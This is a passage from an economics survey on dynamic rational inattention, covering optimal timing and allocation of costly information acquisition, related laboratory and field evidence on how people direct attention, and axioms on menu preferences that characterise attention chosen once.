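The manager's ideal price again moves one for one with a market condition, but the condition now changes every month. It equals ρ times last month's value plus a normal shock with variance σ², where ρ is between 0 and 1 and measures persistence. Each month she buys a signal equal to the true condition plus normal noise, then sets her price. Her loss is the squared error in her price.

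The *precision* of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its noise. If P is the variance of her belief before the signal and V is the variance after it, then

1/V = 1/P + the precision of the signal.

The content of the report doesn't appear in this formula. A surprising report moves her estimate much further than an expected one, but both leave her with the same variance, V. V is also her expected loss, and she starts the next month with a variance of ρ²V + σ². So nothing in this month's report can change how much next month's report is worth to her.

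Davies (2026), in *Persistence, patience and costly information acquisition*, solves this problem for an agent who pays c per unit of precision and discounts each later month by δ. The best plan is

V_t = min{P_t, V*}.

If her variance is above a fixed target V*, she buys just enough precision to bring it down to the target. Otherwise she buys nothing. At the target, the cost of reducing the variance a little further is c/V*² per unit. The benefit is 1 this month, plus what she saves next month by starting with a lower variance. Setting the two equal gives

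1/V*² − δρ²/(ρ²V* + σ²)² = 1/c.

When ρ² = 0.5, σ² = 1, δ = 0.9 and c = 1.25, the target variance is 1, because at V* = 1 the left side is 1 − 0.45/2.25 = 0.8, which equals 1/1.25. If the manager starts with a variance of 4, she buys 0.75 units of precision in the first month. After that, her variance rises to 1.5 between reports, and she buys 1/3 of a unit every month. She could contract for all these reports on the first day. If she ignored the future, she would accept a variance of about 1.12. If precision cost more than about 7.3 per unit, she would eventually stop buying it and let her variance settle at 2.

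Persistence has two opposite effects on her target. Information stays useful for longer, so she acquires more of it, but old shocks also linger and add to her uncertainty. Davies shows that the second effect dominates only when persistence is high enough. At c = 5, for example, she eventually acquires no information if ρ is below about 0.65, so her long-run beliefs become less precise as ρ rises to that point. They then become more precise until ρ reaches about 0.76, and less precise after that. Her total cost rises with persistence throughout.

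The argument also works if the cost is mutual information. With normal beliefs, mutual information equals half the logarithm of P/V, so it doesn't depend on the content of the signal either. *Dynamic Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2018) uses this cost and allows more complicated processes, such as a condition that depends on its values in the last two months. It shows that the agent needs only one signal per period, about a weighted combination of current and past variables. The weights reflect what will help her later as well as now, and she can work them out in advance.

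### Dividing attention among several sources

An agent with several sources must also decide which to study. Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2019), in *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information*, consider an agent who wants to know a weighted sum of several normally distributed quantities. At each moment she divides a fixed amount of attention among them, and she decides when to stop and act.

Suppose the market condition is the sum of two independent quantities, home demand with a variance of 6 and foreign demand with a variance of 1. The manager has one unit of attention per day, and each unit she gives to a quantity adds 1 to the precision of her belief about it. She starts with home demand, where she has more to learn. After 5/6 of a day, the precision of her belief about home demand has risen from 1/6 to 1, the same as for foreign demand, and she then divides her attention equally between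 them. If the two instead have a covariance of 2, studying home demand also teaches her about foreign demand, so she waits 2.5 days before studying foreign demand directly.

The variance of her estimate depends only on how much attention she has paid to each quantity. If she knew her deadline, she would divide her attention to minimise the variance at that date. In these two examples, a later deadline never requires her to pay less total attention to either quantity, so a single schedule is best for every deadline. Liang and colleagues compare this to a consumer who buys more of every good as her income rises.

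A schedule of this kind also does at least as well as any plan that redirects attention after certain results, because such a plan can't reduce the variance to a given level any sooner. The manager could follow the fixed schedule, stop when she reached the variance at which the other plan would have stopped, and act on equally precise information no later than under that plan. This argument doesn't require squared losses. Her findings can still affect when she stops, but not where she looks until then.

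The argument fails if the best division of attention for an early deadline conflicts with the best one for a later deadline. Suppose home demand has a variance of 10, foreign demand has a variance of 1, their covariance is −3, and the manager wants to know home demand plus four times foreign demand.

| Time before she must act | Variance if she studies only home demand | Variance if she studies only foreign demand |
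|---|---|---|
| 0.1 days | 1.80 | 1.91 |
| 1 day | 1.64 | 1.50 |

In each row, the lower figure is also lower than any mixture would give. No single schedule is best for both deadlines, so how she spends her first few hours of research depends on how soon she expects to stop. Liang and colleagues show that, with two quantities, one schedule is best for every decision problem exactly when the quantities' covariances with the target add up to at least zero. Here the covariances are −2 and 1, which add up to −1, so the condition fails.

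Their result covers a choice between two products with normally distributed values, since only the difference between the values matters, but not a choice among three, where the agent needs to know more than one number. If early results make one of the three look hopeless, she has a reason to shift attention to the other two. Using an earlier model with separate periods, Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2017) found in *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition* that after finitely many periods the agent can choose her observations without looking ahead.

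### What makes the results matter

Squared losses are convenient because the loss from an error of a given size is the same whatever the manager believes. But many decisions have a threshold. Suppose she must decide whether to keep or drop a product, and her belief about its profit is normal with a variance of 1. If she expects a profit of 0, learning the true profit is worth 0.40 to her on average. If she expects a profit of 3, it is worth only 0.0004, because she will almost certainly keep the product anyway. Her uncertainty is the same in both cases, but if she has to pay for each report, she would buy another only in the first.

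When the unknown fact has only two possible values, the result also affects how much uncertainty remains. The driver who starts out 80% sure of the north road will be either 92% or 60% sure of it after the radio report, and the variance of her belief is about three times as large in the second case. So she can't know in advance how much uncertainty the report will leave.

### Looking for proof

In *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention*, Yeon-Koo Che and Konrad Mierendorff study an agent who can look for proof of either of two possibilities. Suppose one friend can prove to the driver that the north road is clear, and another can prove that the south road is clear. She can listen to one of them or divide her attention between them. If she listens only to the first friend, proof arrives after one minute on average if the north road is clear, and never if it is jammed. The same is true of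 the second friend and the south road. Taking the clear road is again worth 1, and each minute of waiting reduces her payoff by 0.1.

The driver also learns from hearing nothing. It makes her less sure that the north road is clear if she was waiting for proof that it is, and more sure if she was waiting for proof that the south road is clear.

A driver who leans towards the north road can look for evidence against her view by waiting for proof in favour of the south road. If none comes, she takes the north road once she is 90% sure of it. At that point, searching a little longer would prevent mistakes worth 0.1 per minute, which equals the cost of searching. She can instead look for evidence that confirms her view by waiting for proof in favour of the north road. If none comes, her confidence falls to 50%, and she then divides her attention equally until one friend settles the question.

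| Initial belief in the north road | Value of acting now | Value of looking for contradiction | Value of looking for confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.790 | 0.800 |
| 70% | 0.700 | 0.806 | 0.815 |
| 80% | 0.800 | 0.835 | 0.832 |
| 85% | 0.850 | 0.861 | 0.844 |

At 50% she is already at the point where looking for confirmation means listening to both friends. Between 50% and about 78.5% she looks for confirmation, between 78.5% and 90% she looks for contradiction, and above 90% she drives off at once.

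Looking for confirmation takes longer than looking for contradiction but never leads to a mistake. For a driver who is 80% sure, looking for contradiction saves 0.92 minutes on average, worth 0.092, while the expected loss from error is 0.089, so looking for contradiction is slightly better. When she is 50% sure, it saves only 0.46 minutes, worth 0.046, while the expected loss from error is 0.056, so she prefers to look for confirmation. If the loss from each minute of waiting were more than about 0.119, she would never look for confirmation, and if it were above 0.5, she wouldn't look for anything.

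With a mutual-information cost, a driver who learns at all would stop at the same level of certainty whatever her prior. In this model, by contrast, a driver who starts at 78% never takes the wrong road, but one who starts at 80% takes it 9% of the time. The cost of attention in this model doesn't depend on the driver's beliefs, so she changes her search only because the stakes change.

Che and Mierendorff apply the model to news. They assume that a left-wing outlet reports evidence favouring the right only when it is conclusive, and that a right-wing outlet treats evidence favouring the left the same way. A voter who leans slightly to the right and wants proof that she is correct should therefore read the left-wing outlet. A voter who is already fairly sure of the right-wing position should read the right-wing outlet, and will become surer unless it reports conclusive evidence against that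 position.

The driver's attention depends only in a limited way on what she has learned. Proof ends her search, so she only needs to plan what to do while none has arrived. Starting at 70%, she can plan to listen to the first friend for 0.85 minutes and then to both equally, stopping whenever proof comes. The plan becomes more complicated if the friends can be wrong. Che and Mierendorff report that if false evidence is rare enough, the agent still acts on the first message she gets. If false evidence is more common, one message may not be enough for her to decide, and she may switch several times between different kinds of search.

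### Waiting for a decisive signal

Che and Mierendorff specify in advance what counts as proof and how quickly it can arrive, but Zhong (2019), in *Optimal Dynamic Information Acquisition*, lets the agent choose any signal at every moment. The agent discounts later payoffs, and her cost of information rises more than proportionately with how fast she reduces her uncertainty. Her best plan is almost always to wait for a rare signal that would confirm what she already thinks precisely enough for her to act at once.

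Zhong's example is a firm choosing between new technologies. The firm sets a difficult test for the more promising technology and adopts that technology if it passes. As long as no good result comes, the firm grows less confident, so it makes the test harder and runs it less often. If the firm eventually comes to think the other technology is more promising, it tests that one instead.

Discounting favours this kind of search because such search spreads out decision times. *Time preference and information acquisition* (Zhong 2018) compares three ways to learn which of two equally likely states is true. All three use the same amount of capacity at each moment and take one unit of time on average. The right decision is worth e^(−t) if the agent makes it at time t.

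| How the agent learns | When she finishes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| She builds up certainty at a steady rate | Exactly at time 1 | 0.368 |
| Her belief wanders as weak evidence arrives | At a moderately uncertain time | 0.459 |
| She waits for one signal that reveals everything | At a very uncertain time, often early | 0.500 |

Finishing early raises the discounted value by more than finishing late by the same amount lowers it. A 50% chance of finishing at time 0 and a 50% chance of finishing at time 2 is worth 0.568, compared with 0.368 for finishing at time 1 for certain. For a given average finishing time, an impatient agent therefore prefers the most uncertain timing. *Information Acquisition and Time-Risk Preference* (Chen and Zhong, 2025) extends the comparison to an agent who stops when her belief reaches an upper or a lower threshold. Her finishing time is most uncertain if she always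 tries to jump straight to the closer threshold, using a measure of distance suited to the information cost.

The same impatience explains why the firm's tests get harder. While the firm is confident, it expects a large payoff and loses more by waiting, so it accepts a less precise test that can succeed sooner. As it grows less confident, delay matters less and it can wait for better evidence. If delay instead had a constant cost per unit of time, all the learning strategies in Zhong's model would be equally good.

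A confident agent still looks for confirmation in Zhong's model, but in Che and Mierendorff's she looks for contradiction. Zhong traces the difference to the limit on how often proof can arrive. A confident agent would like frequent, weak confirmation, which Che and Mierendorff's agent can't get directly. She gets something close to it by looking for contradictory proof and finding none.

### Looking again after the world has changed

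The driver and the firm stop searching once they find what they were looking for. If the facts keep changing, the agent has to use each result and then decide when to look again. César Barilla studies this problem in *When and what to learn in a changing world*. The agent acts continuously and doesn't observe her payoffs. Each time she looks, she incurs a fixed cost and a uniformly posterior separable cost.

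Suppose the dispatcher now sends vans out all day. Using the clear road is worth 1 per hour, and which road is clear changes once every ten hours on average. She discounts the future at a rate of 0.1 per hour. Each look reduces her payoff by 0.02 plus four times the expected fall in the variance of her belief. Between looks, her belief drifts towards 50% because she knows the roads may have changed.

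Barilla describes the best policy by two sets of belief intervals, one inside the other. In this example there is one interval of each kind:

- The outer interval runs from 18% to 82%. If the dispatcher looks while her belief is inside it, her new belief will be at one end or the other.
- The inner interval runs from about 33% to 67%. She looks only when her belief is inside it.

Between 67% and 82%, she would benefit from a look if it had no fixed cost, but by less than 0.02. The ends of the outer interval are the same wherever she starts inside it, for the same reason that the driver's best posteriors don't change when her prior does.

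The dispatcher therefore settles into a cycle. Right after looking, she is 82% sure of one road. Three hours later she is 67% sure, so she looks again. About 77% of the time she becomes 82% sure of the same road, and otherwise 82% sure of the other. She then waits another three hours.

Barilla proves that for any payoffs and any cost of this type, the agent eventually either stops learning or follows a cycle with two possible beliefs after each look. Once a look can lead to two beliefs on opposite sides of the long-run average, her belief always drifts back from one of those two. It reaches the inner interval at the same place each time, and the next look can lead to the same two beliefs.

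The dispatcher uses what she learns to choose a road and to decide which change to check for next. In this symmetric example, she waits three hours before looking again, whatever she learns. If one road is clear more often or matters more, she may wait longer after one result than after the other.

When changes are very rare, she has little reason to check, and she looks more often if they become slightly more frequent. But if the roads change too quickly, what she learns goes out of date before it has been useful enough to justify looking. The time between looks grows as the rate of change approaches that point, and beyond it she stops looking.

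Without the fixed cost, she checks constantly. In the example, she stays exactly 75% sure of the road she is using, because the lack of news offsets the drift in her belief. About once every ten hours, news arrives that makes her 75% sure of the other road. She can predict what belief the next piece of news will lead to but not when it will come, whereas with the fixed cost she can predict when she will look but not what she will learn.

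Two agents with the same costs can also end up behaving differently forever if they start with different beliefs. Suppose the fixed cost is 0.04 and the dispatcher can also use a slow road that is worth 0.61 per hour whatever the traffic. If she starts between 41% and 59% sure of the north road, she takes the slow road and never looks. If she starts 70% sure, she waits until her confidence falls to about 65%, looks, and keeps looking forever.

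Barilla calls this a learning trap. In the example, a look would leave either dispatcher about 83% sure. The information cost of that look is about 0.095 lower for the dispatcher who is already 65% sure than for the one who is 50% sure, because she has less left to learn. Never looking again is worth only about 0.03 more to her than to the other dispatcher. The better-informed dispatcher therefore has a stronger reason to look, and each look leaves her well enough informed to want another later.

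Shaiderman and Solan (2026), in *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, give a different reason to stop looking. Their decision maker checks one possible location per period, learns whether the target is there, and must predict where it will be on a final date. Each check can depend on earlier answers, but checking is free, so the results concern only the value of information.

In one example, a target moves around a circle of four locations, going to either neighbouring location with equal probability each period. Once the decision maker finds it, she knows it will be in one of two places next period, and no later check can give her better than even odds, so she can stop searching. Until she finds it, another check before the final date always improves her chances.

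## Do people redirect attention as the models predict?

People clearly adapt their attention to the decision they face. It is much harder to show that they redirect it because of something they have just learned, since most experiments record only the final choice. As with the driver's phone calls, a single signal chosen in advance can lead to the same choices as a contingent attention plan. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs to know what people looked at, in what order, and what they saw each time.

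### Attention adapts to the problem

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) ran four experiments with students in New York. Each screen showed 100 red and blue balls, and the number of red balls determined which action paid. Subjects knew the prior and could look for as long as they liked. They faced each problem at least 50 times, so Dean and Neligh could estimate how often each person chose each action in each state.

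In the first experiment, 28 subjects saw a screen with either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. They chose between a safe option and a second option that paid slightly more than the safe one if there were 51 red balls and less if there were 49. Dean and Neligh added a third option that paid a lot with 49 red balls and nothing with 51, which gave subjects a reason to examine the screen. When there were 51 red balls, the share choosing the second option rose from 28% to 56%. If people always got the same noisy signal, the new option could only have drawn choices away from the other two.

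This rules out attention that never changes, but it doesn't rule out a static model, because the subjects knew their options before they looked and could have chosen a different signal for each menu.

The second experiment varied the reward for a correct answer from 5 to 95 points, where each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning $40. Average accuracy among the 52 subjects rose from 67% to 75%. For 81% of them, the data were consistent with rational inattention under some cost of information.

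A cost proportional to mutual information predicts a much stronger response. In the static formula, the log-odds of being right are proportional to the reward. Subjects were 71% accurate for 40 points, so the formula predicts 89% accuracy for 95 points. Individual subjects showed the same pattern, so the weak response isn't just a result of averaging over people with different costs. Dean and Neligh compared each person's accuracy at pairs of reward levels and found that it rose significantly less than predicted in 66 of 221 comparisons and significantly more in 8.

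The fourth experiment, with 23 subjects, confirmed that similar states are harder to tell apart, which mutual information does not account for. Subjects judged whether the number of red balls was above a threshold of about 50, and their accuracy rose by about three percentage points with each additional ball of distance from the threshold.

Two other costs fit the second experiment about equally well. One is mutual information raised to the power of 4.2, and the other replaces Shannon's entropy with a more flexible measure of uncertainty. The power cost makes sense only if people can't split their learning into small steps. Splitting would reduce the cost almost to zero or, if each step took time, make it proportional to mutual information, which is inconsistent with the data. The second cost is uniformly posterior separable, so it doesn't have this problem. It also fits better when Dean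 and Neligh combine the second and fourth experiments and allow similar states to be harder to distinguish.

### When the prior changes

Dean and Neligh's third experiment tested whether people's posteriors stay the same when the prior changes but still lies between them, as a uniformly posterior separable cost implies. The 54 subjects earned $10 for correctly identifying whether there were 47 or 53 red balls. The prior probability of one state was 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%.

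Dean and Neligh first estimated each subject's posteriors from the problem with even odds. When the prior reaches 75%, a subject who was right 70% of the time in that problem should stop looking and always choose the more likely answer, while one who was right 80% of the time should keep looking and sometimes choose the other answer.

| Prior for the more likely state | Always chose it, among subjects who should have stopped looking | Always chose it, among subjects who should have kept looking |
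|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 0% |
| 75% | 27% | 7% |
| 85% | 29% | 13% |

The differences go in the predicted direction, but most of the people who should have stopped looking did not. The prediction did better for those who should have kept looking, whose old and new posteriors differed significantly in only one of six comparisons, and only at the 10% level. This is fairly weak support, because the comparisons at the two higher priors used only 10 and 8 subjects.

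Estimates for individuals are just as divided. A cost that implies fixed posteriors best described about 45% of subjects, the power cost best described 43%, and the rest seemed to pay no attention. The experimenters changed the prior before each block of problems, so the results don't show whether a person who becomes 60% sure through her own efforts then continues as someone who started out 60% sure would.

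### Preparing for promised news

People also adjust their attention when they expect to receive information later. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* reports an experiment in which subjects could acquire costly information, sometimes with a promise of more information later. The promise led them to acquire less when the prior was symmetric and more when it was asymmetric.

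The driver example shows how both can be optimal. Suppose she starts at even odds, with λ = 1 as before, and a neighbour will give her a free tip that is right 80% of the time, but only after she has chosen her signal. Without the tip, she would become 73.1% sure of one road. Knowing the tip is coming, she gathers no information herself and follows it.

If she starts out 80% sure of the north road, she would normally gather no information. But now she has to decide whether to follow the neighbour's tip or go north whatever he says, and a little information helps with that. After her best signal, she is either 87% sure of the north road and ignores the tip, or 71% sure and follows it.

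The experiment therefore supports the idea that people plan their attention with later news in mind. But participants adjusted their attention before the news arrived, so an agent who chooses her attention only once would do the same.

### Deciding whether to continue

In *Costly Information Acquisition* (2006), Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues observed each step of a search. Their 129 subjects chose among three projects, one of which paid $1 for certain. In one version, the other two paid $21 with probability 0.09 and $10 with probability 0.76. Subjects could pay $1 to find out whether a project would pay out, then stop or pay again.

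The best plan is to investigate the long shot first. If subjects start with the favourite and it wins, the long shot is no longer worth investigating, because an extra $11 with probability 0.09 is worth 99 cents on average and the investigation costs $1. A short-sighted person, who treats each investigation as the last, starts with the favourite because it offers the larger immediate gain.

| Plan | Expected payoff |
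|---|---|
| Long shot first, then the favourite if the long shot loses | $7.11 |
| Favourite first, then the long shot if the favourite loses | $7.03 |
| Pay for both investigations in advance | $7.02 |
| Investigate only the favourite | $6.84 |

Across five games of this type, 63% of first moves followed the short-sighted plan and 34% followed the best one. Gabaix and colleagues conclude that a partly short-sighted model predicts search better than full optimisation. But subjects had little reason to look further ahead, because starting with the wrong project reduced their expected payoff by only 2 to 10 cents, depending on the game.

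About 79% of all moves matched the short-sighted plan, which requires subjects to stop after a win and continue after a loss. This suggests that results affected whether subjects kept searching, although someone who paid for both investigations whatever the first result would have lost only 9 cents compared with the best plan. The game can't show whether results affect where people look next, because only one uncertain project was left after the first investigation.

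### Choosing where to look next

A second experiment by Gabaix and colleagues provides a much better test. Subjects chose one of eight goods, each a row in a table with ten columns. A good's value was the sum of the numbers in its row. The first column was visible, and subjects could open the other 72 boxes one at a time with a mouse. Each box had to close before the next could open, so the computer recorded what a subject was looking at and everything she had already seen. Numbers on the left varied more than numbers on the right, and subjects had limited time.

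The best plan for this task is too complicated to calculate, but *Search with Multiple Attributes* (Sanjurjo, 2017) derives several rules it must satisfy. Within a row, the searcher should go from left to right, because the numbers on the left are more uncertain. She should also leave a row if another looks better and has at least as much left to uncover. Sanjurjo proved the second rule for simpler cases and used calculations and simulations to support it for larger ones.

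Sanjurjo then applied these rules to the records of 390 Harvard undergraduates, who opened about 31 boxes per problem. They almost always obeyed the rule about going from left to right. But they broke the rule about when to leave a row with 49% of the boxes they opened, compared with 71% for a simulated searcher who picked rows at random.

The most direct test uses moments when a newly seen number made the current row look worse than another row that was no more fully explored. Subjects should then have left the current row, but they stayed 94% of the time.

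Subjects moved along one row and then usually started another from the left, as if reading a page of text. When they switched rows, the next row's nearness mattered about as much as its value. Sanjurjo suggests that they committed to several boxes at a time and reconsidered only occasionally. This may be sensible, because boxes closed after each look and reading along a row makes a running total easier to remember. In 31% of problems, subjects chose a row other than the one with the best total so far, and this cost them more than searching in the wrong order.

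The rules assume that every unopened box takes the same effort to open, wherever it is. If changing rows or reconsidering a plan takes extra effort, the subjects' behavior could be rational. Even so, their attention looks like a series of short fixed plans, and they redirect it much less than a model with effortless reconsideration predicts.

Sanjurjo also shows why experiments with only two options are poorly suited to this question. Bad news about one of two goods is equivalent to equally good news about the other, so the agent should always open the most uncertain remaining box, whatever the earlier boxes contained. A result can change where the agent should look next only when there are at least three options.

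In *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* (2021), Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths model a person who gathers noisy evidence about whichever item she is looking at. Her best policy is to look at items whose estimated value is both high and uncertain. They compared this policy with eye-tracking recordings of people choosing among two or three snacks, and concluded that people's value estimates during a decision influence where they look next.

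*Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior* (Jang, Sharma and Drugowitsch, 2021) derives the best times to switch attention between two items. Its model reproduces people's tendency to choose the item they have looked at longer.

Researchers can record where a person looks, but they can't observe her estimate of each item's value. In snack experiments, they usually know only how much she said she liked each item beforehand. A person who looks less at the worst of three snacks may have learned during the trial that it is unappealing, or she may have recognised it at first glance and planned to ignore it. The mouse records avoid this ambiguity because the numbers were random and hidden.

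More recent work in psychology takes a middle position. Turhan (2026), in *New publication in Psychological Review*, describes a theory called MASC, in which people search efficiently and with a goal, but imperfectly. The theory accounts for the finding that people check promising options more often. *A theory of information search in multi-attribute decisions* similarly describes a searcher who holds beliefs about the value of each attribute and updates them as she searches.

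### How long people take

Decision times give indirect evidence about when people stop gathering information. In the capacity-limit model of Steiner and colleagues, where the agent knows how much the right answer is worth, early and late decisions are equally accurate.

In *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (2018), Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki study a person choosing between two snacks who doesn't know how much better one is than the other. If strong evidence appears quickly, one option is probably much better and she can decide. If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, the options are probably close in value, so she has little to gain from more thought and settles for less certainty. Her slower decisions are therefore less accurate on average. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki argue that this prediction matches observed choices better than the standard drift-diffusion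 model, in which the person knows the size of the difference.

This pattern is hard to explain if a person decides how long to think without regard to the difficulty of the choice or the evidence, because more time would then make her more accurate. It could still arise if she recognises hard choices immediately and sets aside more time for them. Even if the evidence determines when she stops, she may divide her attention between the snacks in a fixed way until then.

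### Tracking a changing probability

In the experiments so far, the facts stayed the same while people studied them. In *Discrete adjustment to a changing environment*, Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2017) asked subjects to track a probability that changed from time to time. Subjects left their estimate alone for a while and then moved it in a jump, whereas an ideal Bayesian observer would adjust it a little after each piece of evidence. Some jumps were large and others small, their timing was partly random, and subjects preferred round numbers.

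The usual explanation for infrequent adjustment is a fixed cost, which makes people wait until their estimate is wrong by a certain amount. But then they would rarely make small jumps. *Inattention as a Source of Randomized Discrete Adjustment* (Woodford, 2008) offers a different explanation for firms that review their prices. Between reviews, a manager gives the market limited attention. Her best signal indicates only whether to review her price, and it is noisy, so the time of the next review is partly random.

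Suppose a price that is wrong by x costs the manager x², and a review and a unit of information each cost 1. If she reviews her price 10% of the time on average, the static formula gives the following probabilities.

| Error in the current price | Chance of a review with full information | Chance of a review with limited attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 28% |
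| 2 | 100% | 69% |

The agent sometimes makes adjustments too small to justify a review, and sometimes misses large errors. Both are consistent with what Khaw and colleagues observed.

Woodford's manager redirects her attention in a simple way, since a signal that takes little attention determines whether she makes a thorough review. But she chooses that signal before she learns anything about current conditions. The agent in *When and what to learn in a changing world* also changes her belief in jumps when rare news arrives. The jumps that Khaw and colleagues recorded can't show which of these processes produced them. A subject who followed the evidence closely but disliked changing her answer would also produce jumps.

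### Learning one's pension age

Field data rarely record what people look at, so economists infer attention from beliefs and behaviour. Hentall-MacCuish's study of retirement in the UK uses repeated interviews in which people were asked when they could claim their state pension. The government had been raising women's pension age from 60. Two to four years before they became eligible, 59% of the women affected were wrong about their pension age by more than a year, although the information was free.

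Hentall-MacCuish estimates the cost of attention from how individual errors change over time. The average household would pay between £11 and £31 to learn its current pension age, so a small cost is enough to explain the widespread mistakes. The mistakes matter because employment falls sharply at the pension age, by more than financial incentives can explain. With attention costs estimated from the belief data, the model accounts for 51% of the unexplained fall among richer households. The model accounts for all of that fall if the costs are instead chosen to match it.

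The women who are most mistaken about their pension age react least when they reach it. One might expect the opposite from the model, in which people keep working partly because they don't know when their pension will start, and stop when they find out. Hentall-MacCuish's explanation is that women for whom the age matters little don't bother to learn it and don't change their plans when they reach it. This is good evidence that people adapt their attention to what is at stake.

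Errors also shrink as people approach the pension age, as the model predicts. But they would shrink in the same way if each woman decided at 50 to ignore the subject until she was 58 and then look up the rules, whatever she heard in the meantime. A better test would compare women with the same stakes who happened to hear different news about the reform, and record which of them then looked for more information.

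## Which axioms describe attention chosen once?

For most decisions, there is no record of where people looked, so a theory of attention needs a test that uses only choices, which axioms provide.

The choices an observer sees limit what a test can show. Ellis recounts Van Zandt's 1996 result that hidden information can explain any pattern of choices if the observer sees what an agent picks from each menu in only one state. Economists have therefore turned to richer data. Some study choices among menus, which the agent makes before learning anything. Others study what she picks from a menu in every state, or how often she picks each option.

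### Choosing a menu before learning

The theory for menus comes from de Oliveira, Denti and colleagues (2017), in *Rationally inattentive preferences and hidden information costs*. Their agent picks a menu today. Tomorrow she acquires one signal and then chooses an act from the menu. A menu F is worth

V(F) = the maximum over signals π of [b(F,π) − c(π)],

where c(π) is the cost of the signal and b(F,π) is her expected payoff when she takes the best act in F after each message.

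F ≿ G means that she likes F at least as much as G, and F ∼ G means that she is indifferent between them. With the mixed menu αF + (1 − α)G, she picks one act from F and one from G, and then a coin flip determines which act counts, with probability α for the act from F.

Seven axioms describe these preferences. Three are standard: she ranks all menus consistently, her ranking is continuous, and there is no limit to how good or bad outcomes can be. The other four concern information:

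- *Preference for flexibility.* If F contains every act in G, then F ≿ G.
- *Dominance.* If F already contains an act at least as good as g in every state, then F ∼ F ∪ {g}.
- *Independence of degenerate decisions.* If αF + (1 − α)h ≿ αG + (1 − α)h for some single act h, the same ranking holds with any other act in place of h.
- *Aversion to contingent planning.* If F ∼ G, then F ≿ αF + (1 − α)G.

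De Oliveira and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all seven axioms if and only if the formula for V represents them for some utility function, prior and information cost.

The last axiom contains the assumption that the agent chooses her attention once. For the driver with two roads, even odds and λ = 1, the menu is worth 0.620, so she is indifferent between it and a sure payment of that amount. In an even mixture of the two, there is an even chance that her trip will fall through and she will get the payment instead. She learns whether the trip is on only after she has acquired her signal. Her information is useful only half the time, so she acquires less of it, and the mixture is worth 0.591. She would give up 0.029 to hear about the trip before choosing her signal, the same amount that the driver with the radio bulletin lost by choosing hers too early.

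If she could wait for the news before choosing her signal, the mixture would be worth 0.620 and she would be indifferent. An observer could detect this by comparing the risk of a cancelled trip with a cut in the prize.

| Offer | Value if she must learn before hearing about the trip | Value if she can wait |
|---|---|---|
| The trip is certain and the clear road is worth 1 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| The trip is certain and the clear road is worth ½ | 0.281 | 0.281 |
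| The clear road is worth 1, but the trip falls through half the time and she gets nothing | 0.281 | 0.310 |

In the theory, the last two offers are the same menu because every act in them has the same expected payoff in every state. An agent who values them differently is choosing her attention after the news arrives, and no cost function in the formula for V can fit her valuations.

A stricter axiom identifies an agent with a fixed capacity, like the one Sims described. It requires that if F ∼ h for a single act h, she is also indifferent between F and any mixture of the two. She can choose any signal from a limited set at no cost, so she has no reason to learn less when the trip might fall through. If she is indifferent to mixing any two equally good menus, she always receives the same signal.

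### Recovering the cost from willingness to pay

Let v(F) be the utility of the sure payment that the agent finds exactly as good as the menu F. She chooses her signal optimally, so v(F) is at least b(F,π) − c(π) for every signal π. Rearranging gives

c(π) ≥ b(F,π) − v(F).

Every menu therefore gives a lower bound on the cost of every signal, and de Oliveira and colleagues show that the highest bound for each signal equals its cost.

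Suppose an observer wants to know what it costs the driver to obtain a report that is right 73.1% of the time. The observer asks how much the driver would pay for menus with different prizes for taking the clear road.

| Prize for the clear road | Expected payoff with the report | What the menu is worth to her | Lower bound on the report's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.366 | 0.281 | 0.085 |
| 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.111 |
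| 1.5 | 1.097 | 1.008 | 0.088 |
| 2.0 | 1.462 | 1.434 | 0.028 |

The bound is exact at a prize of 1, because she would choose this report at that prize. At other prizes she does better with a different signal, so the menu is worth more to her than it would be if she used only this report.

Choices can't reveal the cost of a signal that the agent would never use. For instance, she will ignore a signal if a better one costs less, so her choices don't show how much more the worse one costs. De Oliveira and colleagues therefore require that an uninformative signal costs nothing, that a signal higher in the Blackwell order costs at least as much, and that randomising between two signals costs no more than the average of their costs. These requirements don't restrict the agent's choices, and only one cost function both satisfies them and fits those choices.

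If the driver can acquire several signals before she picks a road, and waiting is free, her choices among menus still satisfy all seven axioms. The formula then recovers the indirect cost, which is the least expected cost of building up the signal and so already includes any savings from learning in steps. The recovered cost function also accounts for free news about the roads, because what she learns from it counts as costless information. News about whether the trip will happen is different because it changes which choice matters, not her beliefs about the roads.

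### Two further axioms

The seven axioms allow almost any information cost. In *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences*, De Oliveira and Mensch (2026) add two axioms that require the cost to be posterior separable, meaning that each posterior contributes its own amount to the total.

*Ignorance equivalence* requires that for every menu F there is a single act h with

h ∼ F ∼ F ∪ {h}.

The agent values h, which requires no learning, as much as the whole menu, and adding h to the menu doesn't help her. For the driver with even odds, h is a sure payment of 0.620. If her prior is 60:40 in favour of the north road, the menu is worth 0.640, and h pays 0.80 if the north road is clear and 0.40 if the south road is. A sure payment of 0.640 wouldn't work, because if it were on the menu, she could gather some information and take the payment whenever she remained unsure, which would raise the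 menu's value to 0.652.

A cost equal to the square of mutual information violates this axiom. With even odds, the driver's menu is then worth 0.777. If the menu gains any act that is also worth 0.777 to her before she learns anything, she can acquire her usual signal with probability one half and otherwise take the new act. Halving the chance of the signal cuts its cost to a quarter, so the larger menu is worth at least 0.797. Squared costs fell toward zero earlier because the agent could repeat this same dilution.

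The other axiom is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*:

if F ∼ F ∩ G ∼ G, then F ∼ F ∪ G.

If the extra acts in F are useless on their own, and so are the extra acts in G, they must remain useless together. De Oliveira and Mensch give an example with two equally likely states that violates this condition. Moving the probability of the first state from ½ to p costs |p − ½| + (p − ½)², so learning the state costs 0.75. An agent can do nothing and get 0, or bet on a state, winning 1.1875 if she is right and losing 1.3125 if she is wrong.

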